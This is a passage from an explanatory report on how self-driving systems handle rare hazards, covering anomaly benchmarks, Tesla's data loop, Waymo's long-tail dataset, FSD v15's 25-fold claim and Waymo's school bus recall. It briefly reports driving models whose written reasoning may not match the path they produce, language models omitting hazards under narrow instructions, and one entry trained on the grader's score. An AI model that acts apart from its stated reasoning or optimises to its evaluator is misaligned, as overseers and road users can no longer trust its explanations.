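*CODA* (2022) tests the more basic ability to find unusual objects at all. It uses 1,500 real driving scenes with an average of four unusual objects each, from more than 30 categories. Standard object detectors trained on large driving datasets were scored by mean average recall, which is the share of objects found, averaged over stricter and looser requirements for how closely the detector's box must match the object. No standard detector scored above 12.8 per cent. A detector designed to find objects outside its label set also failed to identify the new ones reliably.

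The *CODA* result is now mainly of historical interest, since it predates the large pretrained networks behind the best recent scores. It cannot be used to estimate how often a car would miss an object in ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose scenes for their difficulty. It does show that if a system computes anomaly scores only for objects it has already boxed, a low cut-off will not help it catch a dog it failed to box.

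### Fog and new objects need different detectors

In the fog experiment described earlier, Schmidt and colleagues detected fog by averaging the network's features over the whole image and measuring how unusual the result was compared with the training images. To test detection of new objects, they also added artificial fog to Lost & Found, a set of street scenes with objects lying in the road.

The three fog densities correspond to visibilities of roughly 600, 300 and 150 metres. The accuracy column below gives the overlap score for ordinary labelling, and the last two columns give the false-alarm rates of two networks, P2F and U3HS, when searching for lost objects.

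| Visibility | Fog detector: FPR95 | P2F: labelling accuracy | P2F: FPR95 for lost objects | U3HS: FPR95 for lost objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added fog | – | – | 16.8% | 26.1% |
| 600 metres | 84% | 75.8% | 16.0% | 45.4% |
| 300 metres | 45% | 73.6% | 15.3% | 43.8% |
| 150 metres | 7% | 68.5% | 17.6% | 40.8% |

The thin fog that the detector mostly missed had little effect on P2F's labelling or its search for lost objects. But in the same fog, U3HS's false-alarm rate for lost objects rose from 26 to 45 per cent. Fog can therefore disrupt the search for unfamiliar objects even when it doesn't impair the labelling of cars and roads.

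A detector for new objects can't simply be used to detect weather as well. Schmidt and colleagues averaged each network's uncertainty over all the pixels in an image. With U3HS, the average was usually lower for images of Indian roads, which the network had never encountered, than for familiar German images. It was higher less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The feature-based detector separated the same two sets almost perfectly, but this may be partly because they were taken with different cameras.

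These tests added artificial fog to clear images, so they leave out effects such as water on the lens. Tesla's visibility classifiers also have to classify the whole image, but in real weather, and Tesla has published no comparable scores for them.

### Detecting that space is filled

The obstacle track in SegmentMeIfYouCan tests only whether a network can identify the parts of the road a car can't drive over. A tree stump counts as an obstacle whether or not the network has a label for tree stumps.

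Occupancy networks apply the same idea in three dimensions. They divide the space around the car into small cubes and estimate the probability that each is filled. If the cubes are 40 centimetres wide, an area 80 metres square and 6.4 metres high contains 640,000 of them. Lidar can provide the correct answers for training without anyone having to name the object, because a cube is filled if a laser pulse returns from it and empty if the pulse passes through. A camera-only car can use a network trained this way, as long as other vehicles recorded lidar and camera data together.

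An occupancy network could mark the space a trailer fills without having to recognise the trailer from the side, which removes one of the weaknesses that may have contributed to the Williston crash. Because it records height, it could also represent the open road beneath the trailer without treating the route as clear. The planner would still have to check that the car fits through the gap.

Benchmark results suggest that detecting an obstacle is easier than recognising that an object is new. On ISSU, with networks trained on Cityscapes, the method by Delić and colleagues reached an average precision of 86 to 94 per cent for obstacles on the road and 29 to 32 per cent for anomalies. These are image tests, not tests of occupancy networks, but they involve the same shift from identifying an object to detecting that something is there.

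Neither SegmentMeIfYouCan track covers trains. The Cityscapes categories include trains, so a train doesn't count as an anomaly. The obstacle track contains objects surrounded by road, while a train at a crossing extends beyond the road on both sides. A method could therefore do very well on both tracks and still fail at Camden.

An occupancy network can mark the road as blocked while boxcars are passing through a railway crossing, which should be enough to make a car stop. But the filled cubes don't show that the train is long. A 15-metre boxcar and a 15-metre trailer fill the same space, so the planner needs knowledge of trains to account for the hundred more boxcars that may follow.

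The cubes over the tracks are empty until the train arrives. With the 80-metre map above, a train at 40 mph would enter the map only about 2.2 seconds before it reached the car's path. The red lamps start flashing well before that, but an occupancy network represents a lamp as a small filled space beside the road, whether it is lit or dark, and does not encode that a flashing light means stop.

The network gives each cube a probability of being occupied, so engineers must still set a threshold that balances missing thin objects against braking for steam. A chain 2 centimetres thick, for example, fills very little of a 40-centimetre cube. In the formula used earlier for Waymo's utility pole, an occupancy network estimates P, the probability that something is there, but not D, the damage from hitting it. A car that used occupancy alone would therefore treat a cardboard box and a concrete block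 of the same size alike.

Some occupancy networks also estimate how each cube is moving or what kind of object fills it. This recovers part of the missing information, but the added labels again come from a fixed list, which the method was meant to avoid.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

One objection to out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is that it flags unfamiliar inputs, many of which a car can handle safely, and misses familiar ones that the car mishandles. For example, a Cruise car hit a city bus that it had labelled correctly but whose motion it had forecast wrongly. An OOD detector would probably not have flagged the bus, because it was an ordinary vehicle.

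Experiments also support the other half of the objection. In the 2021 obstacle tests, a method that measured how unusual each feature was compared with Cityscapes falsely flagged 10,972 regions in 327 images, about 34 per image. Chan and colleagues attribute the poor results of such methods to the variety of road surfaces in the images. The surfaces were unfamiliar, so the detector was correct in a narrow sense, but a car could have driven on them without trouble.

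A monitor can instead predict whether the system is about to make an error. Suppose a network processes 10,000 scenes, of which 1,000 are unfamiliar. It makes errors in 100 of the unfamiliar scenes and 90 of the familiar ones. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would flag all 1,000 unfamiliar scenes, so 900 of its alarms would be unnecessary and it would miss 90 of the 190 errors. A perfect error predictor would raise 190 alarms, one for each error.

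Such a monitor could use signs unrelated to unfamiliarity. In Tempe, it could have detected a problem from either the system's changing labels for Elaine Herzberg or the mismatch between her movement and her predicted path, even if the training data had contained thousands of people pushing bicycles.

Real error predictors are far from perfect. Engineers have to train them on examples of past errors, whereas OOD detectors need no such examples. A good driving system makes few serious errors, and the training examples lack the ones it makes in unfamiliar situations. An error predictor is also a learned system, so it may be confidently wrong about the same strange object as the network it is checking.

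Tamang and colleagues argue for a middle position, in which a model keeps working when familiar things look different but rejects inputs that contain something new. Such a detector would not raise an alarm over every new road surface. It would still raise one over a new kind of statue beside the road, but not over the Cruise bus.

Hodge and colleagues define the goal more broadly, as identifying unusual inputs, uncertainty in the model and unsafe outputs, such as a dangerous plan. In their traffic-sign example, measuring distance from the training data could reveal a sign that was rare in the data. It probably would not reveal a sign that the model had failed to learn, because that sign lies close to training examples.

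Predicting errors is better when engineers have enough recorded errors to learn from, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is more useful when they have none. A car could run both if drivers and following traffic could tolerate the combined false alarms. The monitor should also predict driving errors, because many mislabelled pixels don't affect what the car does.

### Hazards outside the assigned task

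Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, examines a different way of missing a hazard, in which a model that could report the hazard omits it because its instructions are about something else. Shin compares this to the experiment in which people counting basketball passes fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

The study tested general-purpose language models and models that accept images, not driving systems. The driving part consists of 36 written scenarios, which combine six descriptions of a vehicle ahead with six hazards, such as a child entering the road. Four models received each scenario with three instructions. When Shin asked them to report all hazards, they mentioned the extra hazard almost every time. When asked to report the status of the vehicle ahead, they mentioned the extra hazard in 58 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When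 asked to report only that vehicle, they mentioned the hazard in 8 to 33 per cent of cases.

The last result arose partly because the models followed an instruction about what to leave out. Shin replies that instructions also cause the omission in the human experiment. That is a fair defence of the comparison, but the result is still not a perception failure, because the scenario stated the hazard in words and the models did not have to detect it. Other language models judged whether each answer mentioned the hazard.

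The image experiment tests perception more directly but is less related to driving. Shin added a star or a translucent disc to 12 chest-related images and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but mentioned it in 96 per cent of cases when asked to describe everything. In a separate test with written radiology cases, a second model that checked each report for omissions found all 24 missing findings. It also raised false alerts in 3 of 24 cases with nothing to find.

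Shin suggests that driving software optimised for specified hazards may under-report others in the same way. This is plausible but untested. A driving network's limits come from its label set and training, not from a written request to watch only the vehicle ahead. The finding applies more directly to a language model that describes the road to a driver or planner, because the model could leave a child out of its description if the request is narrow.

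The study's control is its most useful part for driving research. Shin counts an omission only if the same model reports the same hazard when asked openly, which separates leaving something out from being unable to detect it. Engineers could do something similar with a driving network by training a small classifier to tell a train from an empty crossing using only the network's internal numbers. If the classifier succeeds and the car still doesn't brake, the fault probably lies after detection, although the information could be present in a form that the planner can't use. Running this test on a Tesla would require access to its network, which outsiders don't have.

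## Rare scenarios in training data: how they are found and added

When a network mishandles an unfamiliar scene, engineers usually train it on more scenes of that kind. These scenes are hard to collect because each condition that makes a scene difficult also makes it rarer.

Suppose a driver meets a moving train on 1 drive in 2,000 and dense fog on 1 drive in 200. If the two are independent, they occur together on 1 drive in 400,000, and someone who makes two drives a day would wait about 550 years to meet both at once. But they may not be independent. A commuter who crosses a railway in a damp valley at dawn will meet them together far more often, so most of the examples may come from a few places.

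A company with three million cars on the road gathers experience much faster. If each car makes two drives a day, the fleet would meet a train in fog about 15 times a day. Those 15 drives are scattered among six million others, so the company has to find them and then get the network to learn from them.

### Estimating how many kinds are missing

Engineers can estimate how much of the long tail they have not yet encountered. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next event will be of a new kind:

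P(new) ≈ N₁ / N,

where N is the number of events in the log and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once. If 400 of 1,000 logged events are of kinds seen only once, the next event has about a 40 per cent chance of being a new kind.

Of the 1,000 events in the log, 400 are the only one of their kind. Each of those 400 would have been new to a log of the other 999, so the next event has roughly a 40 per cent chance of being a new kind.

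The estimate assumes that the next event comes from the same conditions as the log, so a log from Arizona is of little use for estimating events in Ohio in November. It also depends on how finely engineers divide events into kinds. A new kind of event does not necessarily cause a failure, because a car may steer safely around a sofa even if it has never encountered one.

### Ten clips in a million

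Training adjusts a network to reduce its average error, or loss, over all the examples:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. Suppose a training set has a million clips, ten of which show a train in fog. The network does badly on those ten, with a loss of 5 each, and has a loss of 0.1 on each of the others. The ten clips add 50 to a total of about 100,000. Learning them perfectly would reduce the average by 0.05 per cent, and so would a barely noticeable improvement on ordinary driving. A large network may manage both, but training gives it little incentive to learn the rare clips.

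Engineers can multiply the loss on the rare clips by a weight of, say, 1,000, which raises their share of the total loss from 0.05 per cent to about a third. Oversampling, or showing the network the same ten clips 1,000 times each, has roughly the same effect and adds only 1 per cent to the computation.

The larger problem is that ten clips supply a third of the total loss. The network may memorise those particular crossings instead of learning the features that trains in fog share, and a labelling mistake in one clip counts as 1,000 mistakes. False alarms also become more likely. If the true odds that a blurry shape is a train are 1 to 1,000, a network trained with a weight of 1,000 will estimate them as about even. Engineers can correct a probability by dividing the odds by the weight, but they can't do this for an end-to-end system that outputs only a driving path.

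These methods also require engineers to know which examples are rare. Counting labels is enough when a rare object has its own category, such as "train" with ten entries. But it won't reveal an oddly shaped flatbed trailer if the trailer has the same "vehicle" label as an ordinary saloon.

### Tesla's data loop

Tesla uses its customers' cars to help find rare scenarios. Andrej Karpathy, who led the company's AI team until 2022, described the process in public talks in 2019 and 2021 and called it the "data engine". Tesla has since replaced much of its driving software, so the details may have changed.

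The process starts with triggers, which are simple tests that run in customers' cars and save a recording when something looks wrong, such as when the driver takes over or brakes hard, or a detection flickers on and off. When engineers find a failure in these recordings, they request similar ones from the fleet. In Karpathy's example, the network had treated a car and the bicycle on its rear rack as two separate road users. Tesla collected more images of bicycles on racks, labelled each car and its bicycle as one object, and retrained the network.

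Labelling by hand is slow, so software does some of it. Unlike the car, this software works on a finished recording, so it can use what happened later. To label cars that are about to cut in, it finds where a car changed lanes and labels the frames before that. It could label a train the same way, since a long recording would show forty boxcars going past.

Tesla then runs the retrained network in customers' cars in shadow mode, where it makes predictions but doesn't control the car. Engineers compare the predictions with what the driver and the traffic did, add the mistakes to the training data, and repeat the process until the network is good enough to release.

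A failure like the one at Camden should be easy to catch this way, because the driver braked hard. Finding similar clips may be harder, because a search for trains will return mostly trucks if it relies on the features of a network that can't distinguish boxcars from trailers.

The data-collection loop misses an error when the car's software doesn't flag it and the driver doesn't notice it. Suppose a car drives over a crossing just after the lamps start to flash, and the train arrives twenty seconds later. The driver is looking elsewhere and doesn't brake. The network gives the crossing a steady, confident label, so no trigger fires and the car saves no data. Running a new network in the background doesn't help if it learned from the same data and also misses the lamps, because the old and new versions will agree.

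Comparing the network with attentive human drivers is a better check. If a person stops for the lamps when the network plans to continue, the car can save the clip. But people also stop to let out a passenger or read a text message. If such mismatches occurred on 1 drive in 1,000, the fleet in the earlier example would save 6,000 clips a day, of which at most 15 would show a train in fog. The silent network also doesn't control the car, so the comparison can't show what would have happened a few seconds after the network's first mistake.

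Some of these gaps are simple to fix. A company could save recordings from a random sample of drives on which no trigger fired, or from every approach to a mapped railway crossing.

### Separating rare objects from hard ones

Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, searched Waymo's recordings for rare objects that shared a label with common ones. They trained a detector on a tenth of the labelled data and hid the labels of the rest. A second network then learned how densely known objects filled each region of the detector's feature space. Each newly detected object received the score

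r = −log p(x),

where p(x) is the estimated density at the object's features x. Objects in sparse regions scored highest, and the researchers revealed the human labels for those. An automatic labeller handled the rest.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish rare objects from hard ones. A flatbed trailer in full view is rare, and a network will improve with more examples of it. A car almost hidden behind a bus is hard because only a few laser points reach it, so more examples help little. A detector does badly on both, so its errors alone don't show which kind it needs more examples of. When the team picked the objects the detector did worst on, they got mostly hard ones, and performance did not improve. Tesla's triggers could have the same weakness, because they also select cases the network handles badly. For example, a truck in the thickest fog may not be visible in the image at all, so the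 network couldn't learn from it.

The team used vehicles over 7 metres long as a rough stand-in for rare ones. They compared several ways of choosing 1,268 of the unlabelled tracks, or about 3 per cent. Each track follows one object through a recording.

| How the team chose the tracks | Share that were large vehicles |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement among five detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, leaving out distant objects and those with few laser points | 24.6% |
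| Low density in feature space | 30.6% |
| Low density, with the same objects left out | 31.9% |

The search also turned up a motorcycle underneath a trailer, a truck's loading ramp and several labels that were simply wrong.

With automatic labels alone, the detector's average precision on large vehicles was 43.6 per cent. Adding the mined tracks raised it to about 57 per cent, and doubling the number of mined tracks closed the gap to the 60.2 per cent that a detector reached with human labels for everything. That is a large gain for little labelling, but even with full human labelling, the detector did much worse on large vehicles than on ordinary ones, where its average precision was about 90 per cent.

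Like other scores for boxed objects, this one can't find a train that the detector missed. *VLMine* (2024) instead uses a vision-language model (a network that processes both images and text) to describe each camera image in keywords, and counts images with uncommon keywords as rare. This could find a train that the driving detector missed, if the keywords include it. *VLMine* also calls size-based measures of rarity far from ideal. This is a fair criticism of the table above, since a long city bus is large but familiar.

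### Waymo's long-tail driving dataset

Finding rare objects improves perception, but a planner needs examples of rare situations and good responses to them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,021 such situations from Waymo's driving logs, each a 20-second segment from eight cameras. The segments total about 22 hours, although the paper gives the total as about 12.

The researchers searched 6,391,012 miles of recent logs to measure how rare these situations are. They combined rules for events such as a cyclist losing control nearby with searches by Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. These methods matched 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of those, or 0.03 per cent of the total.

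That figure covers all the categories together, including construction zones, cut-ins, loose animals, and rails and cable cars at junctions. It equals about one mile in 3,100, so someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would cover about four such miles. A train in fog is far rarer. Most of the rules also rely on Waymo's automatic labels for detected objects, so they can miss whatever the detectors missed. The Gemini searches depend less on those labels, but someone still has to think of the object to search for.

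Xu and colleagues wanted a better measure than distance from the path the recorded car took, because a car can often steer or brake safely in more than one way. They had trained raters score three possible paths for each situation from 0 to 10. A rater deducted 2 points for a danger, an illegal move or a slow reaction, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency. A model's path earns the full score of a rated path if it stays close enough. At normal speeds, that means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds, with looser limits after five. Outside those limits, the score is

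s × 0.1^(e − 1),

where s is the rated path's score and e is the model's error as a multiple of the limit. An error 1.3 times the limit turns a 10 into a 5. Nothing scores below 4, so a model that turns right when every rated path turns left still gets 4 points. The limits are also generous near people, since a metre can separate passing a cyclist from hitting one.

The gains from the rare data were small. A simple model scored 7.14 on an internal test. Training it on Waymo's rare segments raised that to 7.22, adding more cameras brought it to 7.30, and sampling several answers brought it to 7.39. The released training portion has only 2,037 segments, so this result is weak evidence of what training on millions might do.

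The best published entry, Poutine, scored 7.99. Its developers trained it using the rater score as the reward, which probably explains part of its lead. Xu and colleagues conclude that extra datasets help models built on language models, but their results are mixed. AutoVLA scored 7.56 with three datasets, while HMVLM scored 7.74 with only Waymo's. These models also differed in how they learned to reason, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

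### Generated scenarios

If real examples are too rare, engineers can create synthetic ones. They can edit a recording, as Schmidt and colleagues did when they added fog to street scenes, build the whole scene in a simulator, or produce the video with a generative network. In 2025 Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, described a network that generates what the cameras would have recorded if the car had acted differently. This addresses the weakness of silent comparison, because the simulated car's choices affect what happens next.

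Generated scenes are most useful for unusual combinations. An engineer with good models of trains and fog can combine them in every simulated drive, then vary the speed, the fog's density and when the lamps light up. Once such scenes are in the training data, they no longer count as corner cases under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, but the car may still respond to them wrongly.

Simulation is much less useful for the unlogged kinds of events covered by the Good–Turing estimate. Engineers can't request a scenario they haven't thought of, and a generative network never trained on a towed pickup with its wheels turned will probably show the pickup straightening out.

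A network trained on simulated images also learns the simulation's errors. For example, simulated fog might fade distant objects correctly but omit the glow that real droplets produce around a red lamp. A network trained on it may learn to look for sharp red discs, which real fog would blur. Testing the network in the same simulator would not reveal the problem, because the test images would also lack the glow.

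Two entries on Waymo's leaderboard allow a weak comparison of training with and without simulated data. DiffusionLTF added data from CARLA, a driving simulator, to several sets of recordings and scored 7.72. UniPlan, which has a similar design, used only recorded data and scored 7.78. Xu and colleagues found only minor improvements from extra data in these two models. The models' training sets also differed in other ways, so these results don't show whether simulated data helps.

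### Driving models that reason in words

A general-purpose vision-language model is trained on far more text and images than any labelled driving dataset contains. It can describe the purpose of a level crossing even if its driving data includes only a few. Several developers therefore build driving systems on these models, hoping that general knowledge will fill gaps in the driving data.

Xu and colleagues describe Waymo's EMMA as a single network, based on Gemini, that handles planning, object detection and questions about the road. They tested a much simpler version that took all eight camera images combined into one picture of 768 by 768 pixels. If the cameras share that picture equally, each gets about 270 by 270. At 134 metres, when the Camden car was about five seconds away, a crossing lamp 30 centimetres wide would be smaller than one pixel, too small for the model to make out however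 much it knew about crossings.

Nvidia introduced its own model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which is aimed explicitly at the long tail. As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains, it takes camera images, the car's recent motion and a text instruction, and first writes a short account that links a driving decision to its causes. A second component then produces the path. It starts from random noise ε, and in training it learns from mixtures

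z = (1 − t)ε + ta,

where a is the correct action and t runs from 0 to 1. The network learns the direction from the noise to the action, a − ε, and follows it in small steps when driving.

Alpamayo's written explanations may not reliably show why the car acted, which would limit their value to investigators. The component that produces the car's path has access to the model's internal numbers for the images and the car's motion as well as the written explanation, so the model could write "stop for the train" and still produce a path based on something else. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) states its conclusion in its title and introduces a set of rare scenes from south-west Germany, with reasoning by human experts, to test whether a model's actions match its words.

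Writing out reasoning before acting also takes time. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) proposes changing the reasoning step to remove the main delay, and identifies path generation as the remaining bottleneck.

On Waymo's test, reasoning in words was not clearly an advantage. The lightweight Swin-Trajectory, which uses three cameras and no language model, scored 7.54, almost the same as AutoVLA's 7.56. Poutine and HMVLM scored higher, so reasoning in words may help, but the test scored planned paths on recorded scenes, not actual driving.

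### FSD version 15 and the 25-fold claim

Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 to a first group of customers on 21 November 2026. Tesla trained this version's new vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into internal numbers, on millions of internet videos. In the release notes, which Teslarati published, Tesla says that the encoder improved "the critical intervention rate by 25x".

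Internet video is a sensible source of rare scenes. It probably contains thousands of trains, horse-drawn carts and overturned trucks, and an encoder that has learned to distinguish them may need only a few driving clips to connect each one with the right response. But most videos don't include a record of steering or braking, so an encoder can learn from them what a train looks like, while the rule that a car must wait at flashing lamps has to be learned mainly from driving data. The notes list better detection of road signs, small animals, debris and chains, but not trains or railway crossings.

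A critical intervention usually means that the driver took over to prevent something dangerous, rather than because the car was slow or annoying. Tesla hasn't said how it defines the term or which version is the baseline, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). Tesla promised "25x better handling of safety critical cases", while Phil Duan, who works on self-driving there, wrote that the new version was "25x safer than v14 across the fleet". These claims differ because a driver can prevent a crash that the software would have caused, and a crash can happen without any intervention.

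Nobody outside Tesla can check the figure, because the company has published neither the rates nor the data. Customers had only just begun to receive the software when Tesla made the claim, so most of the evidence must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from test cars, simulation or silent comparison. An early build had been running in Tesla's robotaxis since at least July. *Tesla FSD v15 Early Build Now Running on Robotaxi Fleet* (Internet Info Agency, 2026) put that fleet's total at over 380,000 miles that month. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) cites Electrek's estimate that the new rate would be about one critical intervention per 50,000 miles. At that rate, there would be about eight critical interventions in 380,000 miles, but older software must have driven many of those miles.

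A change in how Tesla collects reports could also distort the comparison. After each takeover, Version 14 kept a menu on the screen until the driver chose a reason. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) says that many annoyed owners pressed "Critical" every time. Version 15 has no such menu. Suppose 10 of every 100 takeovers were truly critical and drivers marked another 40 as critical. Counting accurately would then reduce the total from 50 to 10, a fivefold improvement with no change in the driving. Tesla may not have used the menu answers for its claim, but outsiders can't tell without a definition.

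Early reviews can't settle the matter either. In Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), one reviewer in the first group wanted a few hundred miles before judging how well it drove. Electrek's estimate implies that the old version needed one critical intervention about every 2,000 miles. At that rate, it would have an 86 per cent chance of completing 300 miles without one. Duan himself said the difference shows up only over millions of miles.

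Crowd-sourced figures have been unreliable for similar reasons. In August 2024, Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving data makes Elon Musk lower expectations* reported 331 miles per critical disengagement for version 12.5, based on about five disengagements in 1,591 miles. Fortune (2025) later gave 85 miles on highways for the various 12.5 builds and 724 for version 13.2, a gain that Musk called exponential. The two figures for 12.5 cover different roads and builds, but the large gap between them shows that the first could support few conclusions.

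Tesla's October 2026 safety report predates version 15, so its figures don't cover that release. It gives 6.0 million miles per major collision with FSD on and 2.0 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. Cars using FSD went about three times as far per major collision as the manually driven Teslas, and nine times as far as the average US driver. The figures count any crash in which FSD was active in the five seconds beforehand, and nobody has independently audited them.

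Even if the 25-fold figure is accurate, it may not reflect progress on rare cases. A 25-fold improvement removes 96 of every 100 critical interventions. If 96 of the 100 came from common problems, such as poor lane changes, the software could achieve the whole gain without handling rare cases any better. Tesla would have to publish the interventions by type to show that rare cases had improved too.

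The new version also replaces the drawn cars and lanes on the driver's screen with Reality View, a realistic generated video of the surroundings. Tesla says the network that drives the car also produces this video. The video may look convincing even where it is wrong, and like the old display, it doesn't prove what the planner used.

### Whether more data will exhaust the long tail

Musk's case for version 15 depends heavily on the model's size. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD v15* (2026) reports his claim that a much larger model would handle complex situations without supervision. The model is supposed to have about ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* notes that Tesla hasn't published the parameter counts and that a larger model won't necessarily drive better on every road.

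Collecting more events has diminishing returns if their frequencies follow a power law, as they do in many long-tailed collections. Suppose the k-th most common kind of event has a frequency proportional to 1/k². The chance that the next event is a new kind then falls roughly with the square root of the number logged. Halving it takes four times the data, and reducing it 25-fold takes 625 times. With frequencies proportional to 1/k^1.25, which is a heavier tail, just halving it takes 32 times the data. (The exponents are invented, but a heavier tail always makes the remaining kinds more expensive to find.)

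The reply is that a network doesn't need an example of every kind of event. The failure rate from new events is the chance of meeting one multiplied by the chance of mishandling it. If more data cuts the chance of meeting one from 40 to 20 per cent, and a better encoder cuts the chance of mishandling it from 50 to 5 per cent, the failure rate falls from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, and most of the gain comes from the encoder. The anomaly tests described earlier offer some support for this. A method based on large pretrained networks performed better on a new benchmark than an older method did, though still not well.

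This is the strongest argument for internet video and larger models, but it applies only to failures to recognise what is there. Better features would not have corrected Cruise's forecast for the bus or Waymo's damage score for the utility pole. The world also changes, so the log never exactly matches the roads the cars will drive on next year.

Tesla's past promises are a reason for caution about the timetable. In April 2026, before version 15 shipped, Electrek put the company's record on claims of this kind at "0 for 3" and asked for data when the software arrived. The version 14.3.7 car kept moving towards an active crossing in August, so years of data from a huge fleet had not fixed even a well-known failure, though a better encoder still might.

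Tesla could test this by sorting each version's critical interventions by kind and applying the Good–Turing estimate. If the total fell 25-fold but most of the remaining interventions were each the only one of its kind, the next failure would probably be of a new kind too, and collecting more clips of the previous failure would not prevent it.

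## Stopped school buses: testing whether a fix worked

Robotaxis encounter stopped school buses throughout the school year, so outsiders can compare how the cars behaved before and after a software fix. They can't do this for rarer hazards, such as a train in fog, a towed pickup or a pole in an alley. Waymo changed how its cars behave around school buses in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA was investigating why the cars had continued to pass stopped buses.

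### From a side street in Atlanta to a recall query

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a school bus from a side street. The bus's red lights were flashing, and its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the left side, was extended. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm.

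NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October, citing that one incident. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought there had probably been other incidents.

The school district in Austin, Texas, was already using cameras on its buses to record Waymo cars illegally passing them. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. The district's lawyers wrote to Waymo on 20 November. Their letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), describes a car that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, but Waymo refused.

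The district also complained that five violations had followed a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said that software updates were in place. These violations are weaker evidence against the fix than they seem, because the cars may still have been running the old software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, dates the installation from 5 to 17 November, and all 19 violations had happened by the 14th.

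On 24 November, the director of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had a fix and would file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December, more than three weeks after the last car received the update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient.

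But the violations had continued. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* describes one on 1 December, when a car passed a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. An unfinished rollout can't explain these five violations.

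On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency's reason, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, was that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date.

Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but the query covers 2,895. dpa-AFX (2026) reports that 2,895 cars had been updated by 17 November 2025, whereas Waymo told NHTSA that it had updated all 3,067. Judging from the dates, the most likely explanation is that 172 of the recalled cars had left the fleet by the time the query opened. The discrepancy doesn't affect whether the fix worked.

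### What the car has to combine

The car first has to recognise a school bus, because drivers don't have to wait for a city bus at a stop. It then has to check whether the school bus's signals are active. The NTSB describes the lights on one Austin bus as strobing. If a strobe is lit for a tenth of each second, the lamp is dark in nine out of ten camera images, so the software has to judge the lights over a second or more.

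The car may also have a poor view. In Atlanta it approached from the right, so the bus probably hid the stop arm on its left side, and lamps that face forwards and backwards are hard to see from the side. The arm and lamps would have been easier to see once the car was in front of the bus.

In Texas, oncoming drivers must stop for a school bus unless something such as a barrier or median separates the two directions of traffic. A painted turn lane, which a lane map may show between the car and the bus, doesn't count as a separation.

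The car must wait for a stopped school bus even if it detects no children, because the bus can hide a child until she steps out. A planner that proceeds because the road looks empty defeats the purpose of this rule.

Texas drivers must stop completely for a stopped school bus and wait until it moves again, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. At an ordinary stop sign, a driver who has stopped may go when the way is clear. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Kris Hafezizadeh, the Austin district's transport director, said Waymo's cars treat the bus like a stop sign.

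Waiting correctly for a whole minute is harder than stopping. Suppose the software checks the signals ten times a second and wrongly reads them as inactive in 1 check in 1,000. A one-minute stop contains 600 checks, so the chance of at least one wrong reading is

1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 45 per cent,

if the errors are independent. A car that decided afresh at every check would leave early almost half the time. It needs to remember that it is waiting for a bus, and to move only after steady evidence that the signals are off or the bus has left.

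### Why a stopped car drove on

The recall filing describes cars that were "stopped or stopping" for a bus and then proceeded while its signals were still active. These cars had already responded to the bus, so a failure to detect it is a poor explanation for why they proceeded.

Waymo attributes the behaviour to a conflict between stopping for a school bus and keeping out of its way. Its software has features that keep a car from blocking what the company calls priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. While the car waited, the software could classify it as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and drive it on to clear the path. These features had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. It began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September and which changed how the software predicted what other road users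 intended to do. The new software presumably predicted that a bus letting children off was about to move.

This resembles the Cruise car's crash into the articulated bus, since in both cases the car gave more weight to a forecast than to what was in front of it. Waymo changed the car's priorities so that it no longer puts getting out of the way above waiting for a school bus. The same release included other improvements for stopped school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

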